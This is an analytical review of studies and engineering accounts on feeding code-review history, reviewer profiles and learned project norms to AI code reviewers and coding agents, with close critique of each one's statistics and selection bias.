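A ten-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since even the smaller group produced about 1,850 comments. Developers also resolved more comments per run with both kinds of context (about 0.88, compared with 0.73 in the control group), so the tool's better rate didn't come just from posting fewer comments.

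However, the groups may have contained different kinds of change. Atlassian never states that it limited the control group to changes with a similar predecessor, and judging by the group sizes, it probably didn't. Of the 15,616 runs, almost exactly half (7,839) were outside the control group. Atlassian seems to have split the runs evenly and then sorted the test half by what the search had found. Only 11% of the test half had both a similar diff and review comments, so a control group restricted in the same way would have had roughly 875 runs, not 7,777.

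To receive both kinds of context, a change needs a linked ticket and similar earlier work that somebody discussed in review. Those conditions favour organised teams doing familiar work, and such teams may resolve more comments whatever the model has seen. Suppose that the context had no effect at all. Changes with a similar predecessor might have a resolution rate of 41.9% in both halves of the trial, while all other changes have a rate of 30.7%. The average for the control group would then be

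```
0.11 × 41.9% + 0.89 × 30.7% ≈ 31.9%
```

This is the rate that Atlassian observed, so selection alone could produce the whole gain.

Differences of this size between groups of developers are plausible. The baseline at Atlassian's own site was 14 points higher than the one for its customers, though the two trials may have differed in other ways. The resolution rate also fell within Atlassian, from about 40% to 33%, when the company extended the tool from a limited number of its repositories to all of them, according to its earlier account of the tool. Atlassian attributes the fall to a filter trained on comments from too few repositories, and the rate recovered after retraining.

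The same problem affects the comparison that matters most for learning from reviewers. Atlassian credits the review comments with the rise from 36.9% to 41.9%. But if the tool sorted changes by the context available, the diff-only changes were those whose predecessor had no usable review conversation. Teams that discuss their changes in review may also be more willing to act on a tool's comments, so the five-point rise could be due to either this difference between teams or what the model learned from the conversations.

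To remove the bias, Atlassian could also run the ticket search for the control half, without showing the model the results, then compare only the changes for which the search succeeded. It could also compare all the changes in both halves. A real ten-point gain in 11% of the runs would raise the test half's overall rate by about one point, plus any effect of the diffs in other runs.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues at Atlassian faced a similar problem in an earlier study, when they found that pull requests with comments from the tool merged faster than those without. Sample bias could have caused the difference, so they also compared merge times across all the enabled repositories before and after the tool's wide rollout at the company. Atlassian's account of the history trial doesn't include a check like this.

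### What the resolved comments were about

Even an unbiased rise in the resolution rate might not mean the comments became more useful. In Atlassian's earlier account of the tool, a comment counts as resolved if the author later changed the line it was attached to. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) tested a similar measure on artificial code histories with known defects. The measure counted 72.9% of unfixed problems as resolved. Alenezi built the histories to include misleading edits, such as reformatting the line without fixing it, so real error rates could be far lower.

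Such errors would affect both halves of Atlassian's trial and might largely cancel out, unless the added context led the model to make a different kind of comment, such as more notes about small inconsistencies that take seconds to fix.

One of Atlassian's two case studies shows how this could happen. The tool was reviewing sensor software, and the similar past change came from a neighbouring sensor module. The model inferred from the old diff that a function's signature should use a different form of `const`, which marks data that a program mustn't change. It also made two comments about spacing, and the developer resolved all three. The `const` comment is a good example of local knowledge, because the new code alone didn't show which form the project preferred, but the resolution rate gives each spacing comment the same weight.

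The other case study involved automated tests, and the author resolved all five comments. Atlassian argues that the two comments drawn from the old review conversation "encode team standards". One pointed out that the code saved server responses without checking them, and the other that a class was unused. Reviewers on almost any team might raise either point. The comment that looks most specific to the team asked for a `@cleanupCloneScenario` tag, which the model got from the diff. A model can evidently learn some conventions from old code without help from reviewers.

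### Raw threads and extracted rules

Asada and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal groups by testing Claude Opus 5 on the same changes in three conditions. The model reviewed each change with no project knowledge, with the original review thread, or with the rule that Kleene had extracted from that thread. The code, surrounding files and instructions stayed the same, apart from a few words introducing the knowledge. The prompt without knowledge still mentioned that the project used rules, but it didn't supply any.

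Asada and colleagues chose five rules that contained an exception and built four changes for each, using real files from the company's code. In two, the code broke the rule and the model was supposed to report it. In another, they altered the code so that the rule no longer applied. In the last, the rule's exception applied. This produced 20 cases and 60 reviews. Before running them, they wrote down what each review had to mention and which changes it mustn't demand. One of them then scored the reviews without being told which knowledge the model had received, although some reviews made this obvious.

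| Knowledge supplied | Problems detected | Forbidden change demanded where the rule didn't apply | Forbidden change demanded where an exception applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Original review thread | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Extracted rule | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Showing the model the original threads worked surprisingly well. In one thread, a reviewer had asked a colleague, in a single sentence, to spell out "opportunity" instead of abbreviating it. The model objected to the names `bk` and `phone_num` in new code when it was given that sentence, but not without it. The thread mentions neither name, so the model could generalise from one comment during the review, without a separate step to turn the comment into a rule.

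When given the extracted rules, the model detected ten problems, compared with eight when given the threads. With the threads, it still described the other two underlying problems but left out a detail that the scoring required, such as what a particular number in the code stood for. Claude Opus 5 also scored three repetitions of the whole experiment, and by its count the threads and the rules never differed by more than one case. It was a more lenient judge than the human author, but its scores are another reason not to read much into the difference.

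Putting old comments straight into a prompt looks riskier when an exception applies. In those cases, the model requested a forbidden change four times out of five when given the thread, compared with one in five when it had no information about the project. Review comments rarely state exceptions, so a model given the comment "use our retry helper here" may request the helper even in the code that charges cards.

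An extracted rule can state such an exception, and the model made fewer forbidden demands when it had such a rule. It still made two forbidden demands, plus two more where the rule didn't apply. In two of these four reviews, the model recognised that the rule didn't apply or that its exception did, but recommended a similar change for another reason.

The exceptions may also not all have been the team's own. Kleene often adds material that isn't in the original thread, and eight of the 20 cases relied on the rule's text for an exception or a remedy. One of the authors confirmed six of these from the code. In the other two, both exception cases, a review could lose marks for ignoring a limit that perhaps came only from Kleene. Asada and colleagues acknowledge that building the cases with the rules in view may have favoured the rules.

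### How little five rules can establish

The 20 cases are not independent, because four come from each rule. If a rule is unusually clear, the model may do well on both of the problems built from it. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026) shows how much such grouping can matter. Kwon tested several versions of an AI review pipeline on eight cases with planted defects, running each case three times. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. The p-value for this difference is 0.017 if the runs are treated as independent, but 0.0625 if the eight cases are treated as the units.

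Kwon also calculates that a sign test can't give a p-value below 0.05 unless at least six cases differ, all in the same direction. Five rules were therefore too few, even if all of them had favoured the same kind of knowledge.

Asada and colleagues did account for the grouping, estimating uncertainty by repeatedly drawing five rules at random from their five, with repeats allowed. Supplying the thread raised detection by 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 90). Using the rule instead of the thread added 20 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 40). For forbidden demands, every interval included zero.

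The benefit of the thread over no knowledge is therefore the best supported of these results, but the evidence for it is still weak because the five extra detections came from only three rules. A sign test with three rules improving and none getting worse gives a p-value of 0.25. The increase from one forbidden demand to four is a good reason to test more exceptions, but it is not yet a reliable estimate of the harm.

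The cases also don't test search, because Asada and colleagues gave the model the relevant thread. A working tool would first have to find that thread among thousands. At Atlassian, where the tool had to search, most changes had no similar earlier change for it to find.

### Project history, not one reviewer's

Both companies tested whether a project's history helps a model review new code, but not whether a model can learn what a particular reviewer would say. Atlassian's tool supplies the conversation from a past pull request regardless of who took part, and the resolution rate depends on what the new code's author does in response. Asada and colleagues replaced the reviewers' names with pseudonyms and scored each review against criteria for the code.

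In the naming example, the colleague who wanted "opportunity" spelled out might have accepted `bk` in a three-line block. The scoring counts the model's objection to `bk` as correct either way.

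## Attempts to imitate individual reviewers

Engineers at several companies have described building profiles of individual reviewers. This is quick because a model can process years of review comments in an afternoon. Checking whether a profile resembles the reviewer is harder, and none of these engineers has published a measurement of the resemblance.

### Profiles built from a colleague's comments

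*Building a code reviewer from your team's PR history*, a newsletter article by Zaides, gives the most detailed account. In it, Yaniv, a staff engineer at Zaides's company, explains how he built a reviewer for his team. He built the first version in a couple of hours as a skill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It checked a diff against a list of company conventions and general React advice. His manager found it too generic, and Yaniv expected a hand-maintained list to go out of date.

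He then turned to three years of the team's review comments:

1. A script downloads every pull request comment from GitHub.
2. Claude looks for patterns that recur in each person's comments.
3. Claude writes one profile per engineer and cites the old pull requests behind each pattern.
4. Before asking for a review, the author of a change runs the skill, which applies all the profiles to the diff in a single pass.

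One profile covers Iggy, who objects to any use of MobX, a library for managing data in web applications. Another covers Amit, who works out how many database queries a loop will make. Each of the tool's findings cites the profile and the old pull request it came from. By the end of the first week, every engineer on the team was running the tool before submitting changes.

A colleague then suggested giving each reviewer a separate agent. Thirteen agents ran in parallel on Opus, at the time an expensive Claude model, and a final "skeptic" agent removed duplicates and false positives. Reviewing one 469-line change used a million tokens and cost $20.79. Yaniv cut the cost to $2.99. Ordinary code now labels each change as frontend, backend or mixed and removes the parts of the profiles that don't apply. Three agents on cheaper models review the change using the remaining parts, and only the skeptic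 runs on Opus.

On the same change, the cheap version found ten of the twelve issues the expensive one had found, plus seven new ones. Yaniv counts this as an improvement, but the comparison covers only one change, and he doesn't say how many of the seven were real problems. It also doesn't show whether the tool imitates Amit better, since a tool can find more issues while becoming less like Amit.

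An engineer at mabl (2026), a software-testing company, wrote down a colleague's habits by hand instead of mining them from past reviews. The colleague, Mauro, suggests a named set of values whenever he sees three unexplained numbers in a row, and he won't let anyone switch off an automatic check without giving a reason. Writing the agent took an afternoon because Mauro already applied much the same list of habits, in the same order, to every pull request. A reviewer this consistent is the easiest kind to copy, but a team could also put that reviewer's standards in an ordinary instruction file more easily than anyone else's.

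*I built an AI code reviewer of myself*, from mabl, describes profiles of several experienced engineers, each built from about a thousand of that engineer's old review comments. One profile focuses on security, and another checks whether the codebase already has the code that the author wants to add. The profiles review each change in turn before the author pushes it, and the reviews repeat until no profile finds any more issues.

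The post's author also built a profile of himself. Its first rule is to ask "Why?", his most common review comment, and the copy now posts that question on every diff. In *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, Allspaw (2026) argues that when an experienced engineer can't understand a change, the confusion is the finding, because it shows that the code is too complex or its purpose unclear. A model can process almost any code, so it can't give the same signal. When the engineer asks "why?", colleagues learn that a capable reader got lost or doubted that the change was needed. They learn nothing about a particular change from a question that appears on every diff, though it may still prompt an author to write a better explanation.

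The evidence that these copies resemble the real reviewers is that people recognised them. Yaniv's colleagues reacted to the output with remarks like "yep, that's exactly what Amit would have said", and at mabl the author recognised his own habits. This is weak evidence, partly because Yaniv's tool labels each finding with the name of the profile, so readers know whom it is supposed to resemble. An objection to a loop full of database queries also doesn't identify a particular reviewer, because many backend engineers would make it. And if the tool missed something Amit would have objected to, nobody would notice unless Amit reviewed the change too.

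### Huston's audit of twelve reviewers

In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (2026), Cate Huston mined a team's review comments to find out whether automatic checks could screen changes before a person reviewed them. Her results also show how unevenly individual reviewers apply the standards that a profile would copy.

Huston chose a team with mixed levels of experience and AI use, whose open-source repository she knew well. Claude first identified the strongest reviewers, starting from three names that she asked it to confirm or reject. It then collected 4,176 comments and review summaries by twelve reviewers, from more than 1,700 pull requests over about 20 months. For each reviewer, a separate agent extracted patterns in what that person flagged, producing about 300 patterns in all. Another agent combined these into 67 themes, which Claude turned into 57 proposed checks. Claude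 also set aside 16 norms that pull request authors had disputed at least once and recommended against enforcing them mechanically.

Agents then audited about 500 pull requests merged in the six weeks from the start of September. For each one, they took the version the first reviewer had seen, worked out which checks it would have failed, and looked for any sign that review had caught the problems. More than half failed at least one check. The agents found about 700 problems in total, and 71% had never been raised by a person or by the AI reviewers already running on the repository.

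| Kind of check | Number of checks | Problems raised by people or bots | Problems raised by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as concurrency | 12 | 75% | 43% |
| Style guide | 11 | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 8 | 14% | 9% |
| Suitable for automatic checking on every push | 26 | 10% | 5% |

Reviewers apparently notice problems that take thought and overlook those that a simple program could find. But Huston warns that the figures for judgement are probably too high. The agents could see the review history, and the checks came from these same reviewers' comments, so a check may partly describe what a reviewer had already said. The agents also simulated the automatic checks instead of running them, and they could see only what people wrote on GitHub. A second pass over every eighth pull request agreed with about nine in ten of the findings it was confident about.

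Most pull requests (92%) had only one reviewer, and another 6% had none, so there was rarely a second reviewer to catch what the first missed. Individual reviewers raised between 0% and 38% of the problems in the changes they reviewed, with a median of around 20%.

The checks came from all twelve people, so these percentages don't show how often reviewers failed to apply their own standards. For example, a reviewer who had never cared about the team's rule on dependency injection (handing a component the things it needs instead of letting it create them) would count as missing it every time. Better evidence of inconsistency comes from 65 cases in which someone flagged a problem in one pull request and let the same problem through in another. Huston got the impression from reading the examples that the missed problem was often in a side change rather than the main part of the pull request.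 To turn the 65 cases into a rate, we would need to know how many chances reviewers had to be inconsistent.

Huston also checked whether the missed problems did any harm. Claude traced problems that review hadn't raised and looked for a later bug fix, hotfix or revert that touched the same lines. Of the 345 it could trace, 20 were followed by a fix, compared with about 17 expected from other new code in the same pull requests, adjusted for size. If 17 is the right expectation, chance alone would produce 20 or more about a quarter of the time. But a count as small as 20 is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 12 to 31, so the missed problems could still lead to a good many extra fixes.

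Huston read the 20 cases and found that only about half of the fixes addressed anything the check plausibly described. The clearest matches were missing tests. She notes that some changes had only two days of follow-up and none had more than 42, and that bug fixes don't capture slower problems, such as dead code that people have to read around for years. Even so, the result made her less sure that the misses mattered. If many of them were harmless, the reviewers may have been right not to comment on some of them.

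### Copying what a reviewer lets through

If a reviewer asked for the retry helper three of the ten times they could have, an exact imitation would include that request about 30% of the time.

Some people who build profiles want this selectivity. *Build Review Persona*, a set of instructions on skills.sh, has a coding agent mine someone's review history and write a "review as me" command. The agent turns silent approvals, and topics the person never mentions, into a list of things not to comment on. Under these instructions, a copy of someone who comments on 30% of pull requests should also comment on 30%. Reviewing well includes knowing what to leave alone, and a copy that flagged everything would be a nuisance. But a reviewer may say nothing about tests because a colleague always checks them, or because the team always writes them. The profile would then suppress comments about tests even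 on a change nobody else was going to check.

Scoring against the reviewer's real comments doesn't favour copying the 30% rate either. In the helper example, a copy that posts the request all ten times will match all three real requests, for 100% recall and 30% precision. A copy that posts it three times at random will match 0.9 of them on average, which gives it 30% for both. To beat the first copy's precision, the model would have to predict which three places the reviewer would pick. It might do this by learning that the reviewer skims side changes, but reproducing those lapses would be of little use to the team.

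The usual reply is that nobody wants a tool to copy the reviewer's lapses, and that it should apply the reviewer's standards more reliably than the reviewer does. The hope in the mabl post is to get a good reviewer's judgement "on every change — not just the ones they happen to catch", and Huston considers inconsistency a prime reason to move mechanical work to automatic checks. This reply is convincing when the whole team shares the standard. Everybody on Huston's team flagged leftover dead code and debugging code, so a tool that always flags them does what they all want.

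It is less convincing for standards that only some of the team holds. Dependency injection was the architecture rule raised most often, but only half the reviewers ever raised it. Seven of the twelve asked for missing tests during the 20 months. Huston concludes that review enforces standards the team hasn't necessarily agreed to.

Pooling the profiles makes this worse. With a single human reviewer, a developer has to deal with one person's preferences. If twelve reviewers each have one rule that nobody else shares, a tool that runs all their profiles will apply all twelve rules to every change, and some will conflict. Yaniv's tool and mabl's both work this way, although Yaniv's names the colleague behind each request, so the developer can ask that person whether it matters.

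The team behind MSBuild, Microsoft's build tool, chose to remove that information. In *Proposal*, a pull request to the project, the GitHub user T-Gro (2026) added an AI reviewer with 24 areas of concern. A model had derived these, along with 99 rules, from 10,081 GitHub comments written between 2016 and 2026. An early commit named the agent after one of the maintainers. A later one renamed it `expert-reviewer`, deleted the comment counts and references to old pull requests, and presented the contents as "authoritative engineering guidance". A colleague merged the change the day after T-Gro opened it for review.

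*Expert Reviewer Extraction Pipeline* (T-Gro, 2026) sets out a general method for deriving rules from a reviewer's past comments, including a step that anonymises the rules. The pipeline collects everything that one user has written in a project's issues, pull requests and discussions. A model reads about 200 of the comments to propose categories, then classifies the rest and derives a rule from each. The pipeline also checks whether the files mentioned in old comments still exist. If a file no longer exists, the pipeline keeps the rule but removes the reference to the file.

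Without the counts, contributors can't distinguish a rule that the maintainer repeated a hundred times from one mentioned only a few times, although someone who has reviewed a project for ten years probably knows what it needs. It is considerate not to name a bot after a colleague, but the project could have removed the name and kept the counts.

### A reviewer's voice and a reviewer's standards

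Many of these tools copy how reviewers write as well as what they object to. Yaniv's tool writes in each engineer's voice, and the skills.sh instructions call for real comments as examples of tone. People recognise a colleague's phrasing more easily than their judgement, so tone may explain some of the resemblance that colleagues noticed.

Researchers also use "persona" for the person reading a comment. *From Generic to Personalized* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) sorted 16 participants into two problem-solving styles, Abi and Tim. Each participant read three pieces of code, each with its original review comment and two versions of that comment by GPT-5.2. The Abi version explained the issue step by step, and the Tim version was short and direct. Participants didn't know which version was which.

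Depending on the group and the piece of code, between 38% and 63% of participants preferred the comment written for their own style, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three comments. Each group had only eight people, so these percentages represent three and five people, and Cynthia and colleagues present the results as preliminary. Both groups valued practical suggestions and help with learning more than brevity.

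The three comments on each piece of code all raised the same underlying issues, so the study varied only how those issues were explained. A reviewer profile has to change which issues the model raises. A model could do both, raising the points that Amit would raise and explaining them in a way that suits the person who wrote the code. The method of Lin and colleagues, which gives more weight to experienced reviewers during training, also doesn't teach a model one person's standards.

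### The swapped-history test

A profile of Amit ought to predict Amit's comments better than a profile of Iggy does. Many teams already have the records to test this, but no published study appears to have done so with code reviewers. The test could work like this:

1. Choose a cut-off date and a reviewer, A, who wrote plenty of comments both before and after it.
2. Using only comments from before that date, build one profile from A's comments, one from those of a colleague, B, and one from the whole team's. Use the same number of comments for each.
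3. Have a model review the changes that A reviewed after the date, once with each profile and once with none. Include changes that A approved without comment.
4. Remove names and differences in tone, and score each review against the points that A really made.

If a model imitates reviewer A better with A's profile than without a profile, but does equally well with reviewer B's profile, it has learned the team's standards, or perhaps just good practice. To show that the model learned something particular to A, A's profile has to work better than B's.

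Even that could mislead, because A may simply write clearer comments, which make a better profile for any purpose. The remedy is to run the test in both directions. In this invented example, each figure is the share of a reviewer's later points that the model found:

| Profile | A's later comments | B's later comments |
|---|---|---|
| From A's past | 30% | 28% |
| From B's past | 22% | 21% |

A's profile beats B's by eight points on A's comments, which looks like successful imitation. But it also beats B's by seven points on B's own comments. The average advantage of using a reviewer's own past is therefore

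```
((30 − 22) + (21 − 28)) / 2 = 0.5 percentage points
```

A and B should also review the same part of the codebase. If A looks after billing and B looks after the website, A's profile may do better than B's on billing changes just because it mentions the right functions.

By Kwon's sign-test calculation, a convincing result would need at least six reviewers. Huston's data would be a good place to start. Her twelve reviewers wrote an average of 348 comments and summaries each, and her agents extracted each person's patterns separately before merging them.

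The scoring could also separate a reviewer's standards from their lapses. After the main test, A would review the points that only the model had raised, without knowing which profile produced them, and mark those they would have wanted someone to raise. A profile that predicts A's comments poorly might still do well on this second measure, and it would then offer the consistency that the mabl author wants.

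Splitting the history by date keeps A's near-identical comments on a single pull request from landing in both the profile and the test. It also matters because reviewers may change over time. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents. Their average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.6% in the later half. About half became more approving, and 28% became less so.

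The reviewers' comments also changed over time. Yu and colleagues encoded each comment's meaning as numbers, then averaged each reviewer's early and late comments separately. The average distance between the two was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled each person's comments at random. This difference probably exaggerates how much the reviewers changed, because comments on the same pull request tend to concern the same code, and splitting by date mostly keeps them together while shuffling scatters them across both halves. The reviewers may also have been reviewing different kinds of code later. Whether the reviewers or the code changed, a profile built from last year's comments may fit this year's less well, and a random split would hide the problem.

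NuGet's *Personas 0.4.12* documents a program that builds a profile of a chosen engineer. When the engineer has made a similar comment at least three times, the program tries to write an automatic check. By default, it keeps the check only if the check catches at least half of the original cases without too many false alarms. As a partial test of whether it has learned the engineer's standards, the program can replay old pull requests that the engineer reviewed, with the engineer's comments hidden, and measure how many of the engineer's concerns it recovers.

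The documentation gives no results and doesn't mention a split by date or a comparison with another engineer's profile. It also doesn't mention rebuilding the profile without the hidden comments, so the program may be tested on comments it has already learned from. The program counts a false alarm when a check flags a file the engineer didn't comment on, so it could discard a good check because the engineer overlooked the same problem elsewhere.

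Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, did swap people's histories, but the people were developers instructing a coding agent, not reviewers. They used 206 recorded sessions from 13 developers. A model read about 80% of each developer's sessions and wrote a skill describing that developer's preferences. A coding agent then attempted the tasks from the remaining sessions, while a second model played the developer and asked for whatever was still missing. A third model scored the finished work out of 100. Huang and colleagues repeated this with five random splits of the sessions.

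| Skill given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.27 |
| The developer's own | 67.64 |
| Another developer's, chosen at random | 67.75 |
| Pooled from all 13 developers | 68.38 |

Huang and colleagues found that the developer's own skill did no better than another developer's. It scored 2.4 points higher than no skill, but the gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.084). If they had compared it only with no skill, that gain might still have been mistaken for successful personalisation. The pooled skill's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.003). The simulated developer had to follow up in 65 of 210 runs when the agent had the developer's own skill, compared with 52 when it had no skill.

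The results could still be different for code reviewers. Huang and colleagues scored whether the agent completed the task, which it could do in a way the developer disliked. The skills in their study mainly covered communication and working habits and avoided assumptions about languages and frameworks, so they left out much of what reviewers comment on. The researchers also split the data randomly, which assumes that preferences don't change.

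Personal skills did help more when the developer's history included several sessions closely related to the new task. If that is also true of reviewers, a profile of Amit might predict his comments well on database code and poorly on anything else. A swapped-history test should therefore report separate scores for code similar to what the reviewer has reviewed before and for unfamiliar code.

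## Agents that write code to a project's learned standards

A coding agent that knew a project's standards could use `with_retries` in its first draft, so no reviewer would have to ask for it. Researchers and engineers have tried to teach agents such standards from review comments, accepted changes, documents and existing code. Success is harder to measure for these agents than for a reviewer model, because there is no held-out review comment to compare their code with, and a task's tests seldom check whether code follows conventions.

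### How projects receive agents' pull requests

Maintainers merge most of the pull requests that coding agents open, but the rate varies widely between agents. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) reports a merge rate of 72% for changes that don't alter a project's automated build and deployment settings. The rate was 41% for Copilot and at least 77% for OpenAI's Codex.

Projects merge a larger share of pull requests when people are more involved. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) found that projects merged about 48% of pull requests when an agent both wrote and committed the code, 64% when a person committed the agent's code, and 82% when the records name a person as both author and committer. People may put more work into changes they already want, so these differences don't show that human editing brought the code up to standard.

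A merge is also weak evidence that anyone checked the code against local standards. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) studied agents' pull requests created up to July 2025. Of the merged pull requests, 58% were merged within six minutes of being opened. Only about 40% of all the pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's.

Russo also compared how long agents' and humans' pull requests took to be merged or closed in the same 280 repositories. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for humans' (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, a typical wait of several hours becomes about 2.8 times as long for an agent's pull request and 2.2 times as long for a human's. Rejection rates showed the same pattern.

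These differences are consistent with agents lacking local knowledge that only some projects insist on. But the size of agents' pull requests also varied more between repositories, and authors determine size before review, so part of the difference may come from the tasks people give to agents. More than half of the repositories had an instruction file for agents, but its presence explained almost none of the variation. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studied agents' fixes for slow code, found that a repository's record of merging agents' work predicted a merge better than the content of the fix did.

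Review comments give more direct evidence of what agents miss. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories for the names of existing code outside the change. One reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function", naming a function in a file the agent hadn't touched. Farrag's program found such a reference in 6.5% of comments, compared with 1.1–1.4% expected by chance.

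The true share is probably higher. In a checked sample of comments on agents' pull requests, about 82% of the references the program found were real, and it found about 59% of the real ones. That implies a share of roughly 6.5% × 0.82 / 0.59, or 9%, although the 59% figure is based on very few comments.

People's pull requests get such comments too. The odds of getting one rise with repository size, at nearly the same rate for people as for agents. The simplest explanation is that larger repositories contain more helpers to mention. An agent could find many of these helpers by searching the code, without seeing any past reviews.

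The comments also leave out many of the worst mismatches. Farrag cites research showing that most rejected agent pull requests were closed without any inline comments. An agent can't learn the project's standards from these rejections if nobody explained them.

### Accepted comments as rules at Microsoft

Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe how they turned review comments into instructions for coding agents at Microsoft. An agent writes code and checks it against a checklist, and then a person reviews it. If the engineer who receives a comment accepts it, they ask whether the same mistake would plausibly recur elsewhere. If so, the team adds a rule to the instruction file that all its agents share.

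In this process, a person decides how widely a comment applies, unlike in Bugbot or Kleene. One rule requires engineers and agents to add every new internal HTTP client, the object a program uses to make web requests, to a security policy's allowlist. The team keeps the rule's scope and reason with the comment that prompted it, so a later reader can check whether the rule still matches what the reviewer asked for.

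Over four weeks and 11 recorded working sessions, the file grew from 5 general rules to 18, plus at least 15 standards for the team's programming language. By Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's own count, only seven of the 18 rules came from human reviewers, with four from automated review tools, four from the team's own analysis and three from errors in production. They nevertheless introduce the rules as products of real review feedback.

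Their main result is that nine kinds of mistake never recurred after the team had written rules against them. They count 74 exposures, meaning chances for one of the nine to come back. Even if these had been 74 independent trials, having no recurrences would leave room for a real recurrence rate of up to about 4%. The upper 95% bound is the rate p at which 74 clean trials in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

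```
(1 − p)^74 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/74) ≈ 0.040
```

The evidence is weaker than that because every session after a rule was added counts as an exposure, whether or not anyone wrote the relevant kind of code in it. A rule from the first session therefore has ten exposures, and a rule from the fifth has six. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for generating code. If only those four counted, there would be at most 36 exposures for the nine mistakes, and the upper bound would be about 8%. The nine mistakes also share the same sessions, so the exposures aren't independent.

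The study had no control group, so nobody knows how often the mistakes would have recurred without the rules. If an agent with no rules made each of these mistakes in 2% of sessions, the chance of seeing none in 74 independent exposures would be 0.98^74, or about 22%. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge that their result is observational and propose giving the same stream of tasks to agents with and without the rules. GitHub's trial of Copilot's memory shows that a company can run such a comparison in production.

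They also report that reviewers now spend more of their time on design. In 36 reviews, only 14% of comments concerned mechanical errors or style. There is no figure from before the rules, so the only evidence of a change is what reviewers told them.

One of the team's early rules required programmers to release every object of a certain type after use. A later rule forbade this for HTTP clients from a shared factory, because the factory manages their lifetime. The team noticed the contradiction during a code review and narrowed the early rule. A person had written both rules, so human-written rules can omit exceptions too.

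Another rule looks too broad as they summarise it. An agent had written a condition of the form `!A || !B || !C` (not A, or not B, or not C), which they describe as always true, and the rule requires `!A && !B && !C` instead. The "or" version is always true only when A, B and C can never all hold at once, for example when each tests whether the same value equals a different number. In code that rejects a request unless it passes all three checks, "or" is correct, and an agent that followed the rule literally would introduce a bug.

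### Learning from accepted changes

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, taught an agent from a project's accepted changes instead of its review comments. The agent works through old changes like this:

1. A model writes a task description from an old change, leaving out how the project solved it.
2. The agent attempts the task on the code as it stood before the change, without seeing the accepted solution.
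3. The agent sees the accepted diff and compares it with its own attempt, looking at which files changed, the logic, the use of internal functions and the style.
4. It adds, revises or withdraws entries in a skill document, which it can consult on later tasks.

If the agent wrote its own retry loop and then saw that the accepted change called `with_retries`, it could record that the project has a retry helper. The blind attempt stands in for a human author's first draft, which the final diff no longer shows. It also focuses the lessons on mistakes the agent makes, much as Kleene's reproduction test keeps only the comments its model missed. But the diff doesn't show whether the project requires the helper or the author happened to use it.

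Li and colleagues tested this on one internal repository, used for training AI models by reinforcement learning. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, learned from 24 changes and then attempted seven tasks from a later period. It either worked through the changes one at a time, updating a single document, or studied them separately and merged the lessons afterwards. With either method, it learned from all 24 changes or only from those in the test task's category, such as concurrency.

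One measure was file overlap, which is the number of files that both the agent and the accepted change edited, divided by the number that either edited. If the accepted change edits `billing_client.py` and its test file, and the agent edits `billing_client.py` and `retry.py`, the overlap is one file out of three, or 33%. The table also shows how much longer the agent's patches were than the accepted ones. Each cell gives the result without the skill document, then with it.

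| How the agent learned | File overlap | Extra length |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, all changes | 61% → 80% | 159% → 69% |
| Separately, same category | 68% → 80% | 88% → 62% |
| Separately, all changes | 72% → 81% | 106% → 80% |
| One at a time, same category | 71% → 71% | 113% → 122% |

The rise from 61% to 80% probably overstates the benefit. The way a skill document is built can't affect an agent that doesn't use one, so that agent's four overlap scores should differ only by chance between runs. They range from 61% to 72%, and the largest gain is measured from the lowest of them. Across all four rows, average overlap rises from 68% without a skill document to 78% with one.

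Even that average is based on seven tasks, so one task that goes from no overlap to complete overlap raises it by 14 points. This happened in one task, where the agent with skills edited exactly the right file and the agent without them edited an unrelated module.

Two language models also compared the patches in pairs. When learning was separate for each category, they judged the patch from the agent with skills closer to the accepted logic in 50% of comparisons and the other agent's patch closer in 25%. On code style, they preferred the patch from the agent with skills in 27% of comparisons and the other agent's in 38%. The skills seem to have helped the agent find the right place in the code and avoid redundant code more than they helped it match the project's style. Li and colleagues don't report whether the patches passed any tests.

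### Norms from documents and existing code

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a system that prepares a project's norms before an agent receives any task. Each norm consists of a rule, the files it covers, the condition for applying it, and any exceptions.

Some norms are already written down. The contribution guide for Jinja, a Python library that fills in text templates, requires a changelog entry with every code change. Qwen 3.5 Flash, one of the models He and colleagues tested, added an option to a Jinja filter (a function that transforms a value inside a template). It wrote tests, updated the function's documentation and passed all 171 functional checks, but it left out the changelog entry, which the task description hadn't mentioned.

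RepoNorm takes such requirements from guides, configuration files and automated workflows. It matches each quotation to the original text, and then a model checks whether the quotation supports the whole rule. For example, "For new tests, use pytest" can support a rule about new tests but not one about existing tests.

Other norms exist only in the code, and RepoNorm tests them by looking for counterexamples. For example, several Jinja filters return a configurable "undefined" value when given an empty list. This suggests that every filter that reduces a list to a single value should do the same. RepoNorm lists the functions in the relevant file, and a model inspects them. Five filters fit the rule, but `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list and `join` returns an empty string. RepoNorm narrows the rule to filters that pick one element from the list, such as `first` and `max`, and checks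 it again.

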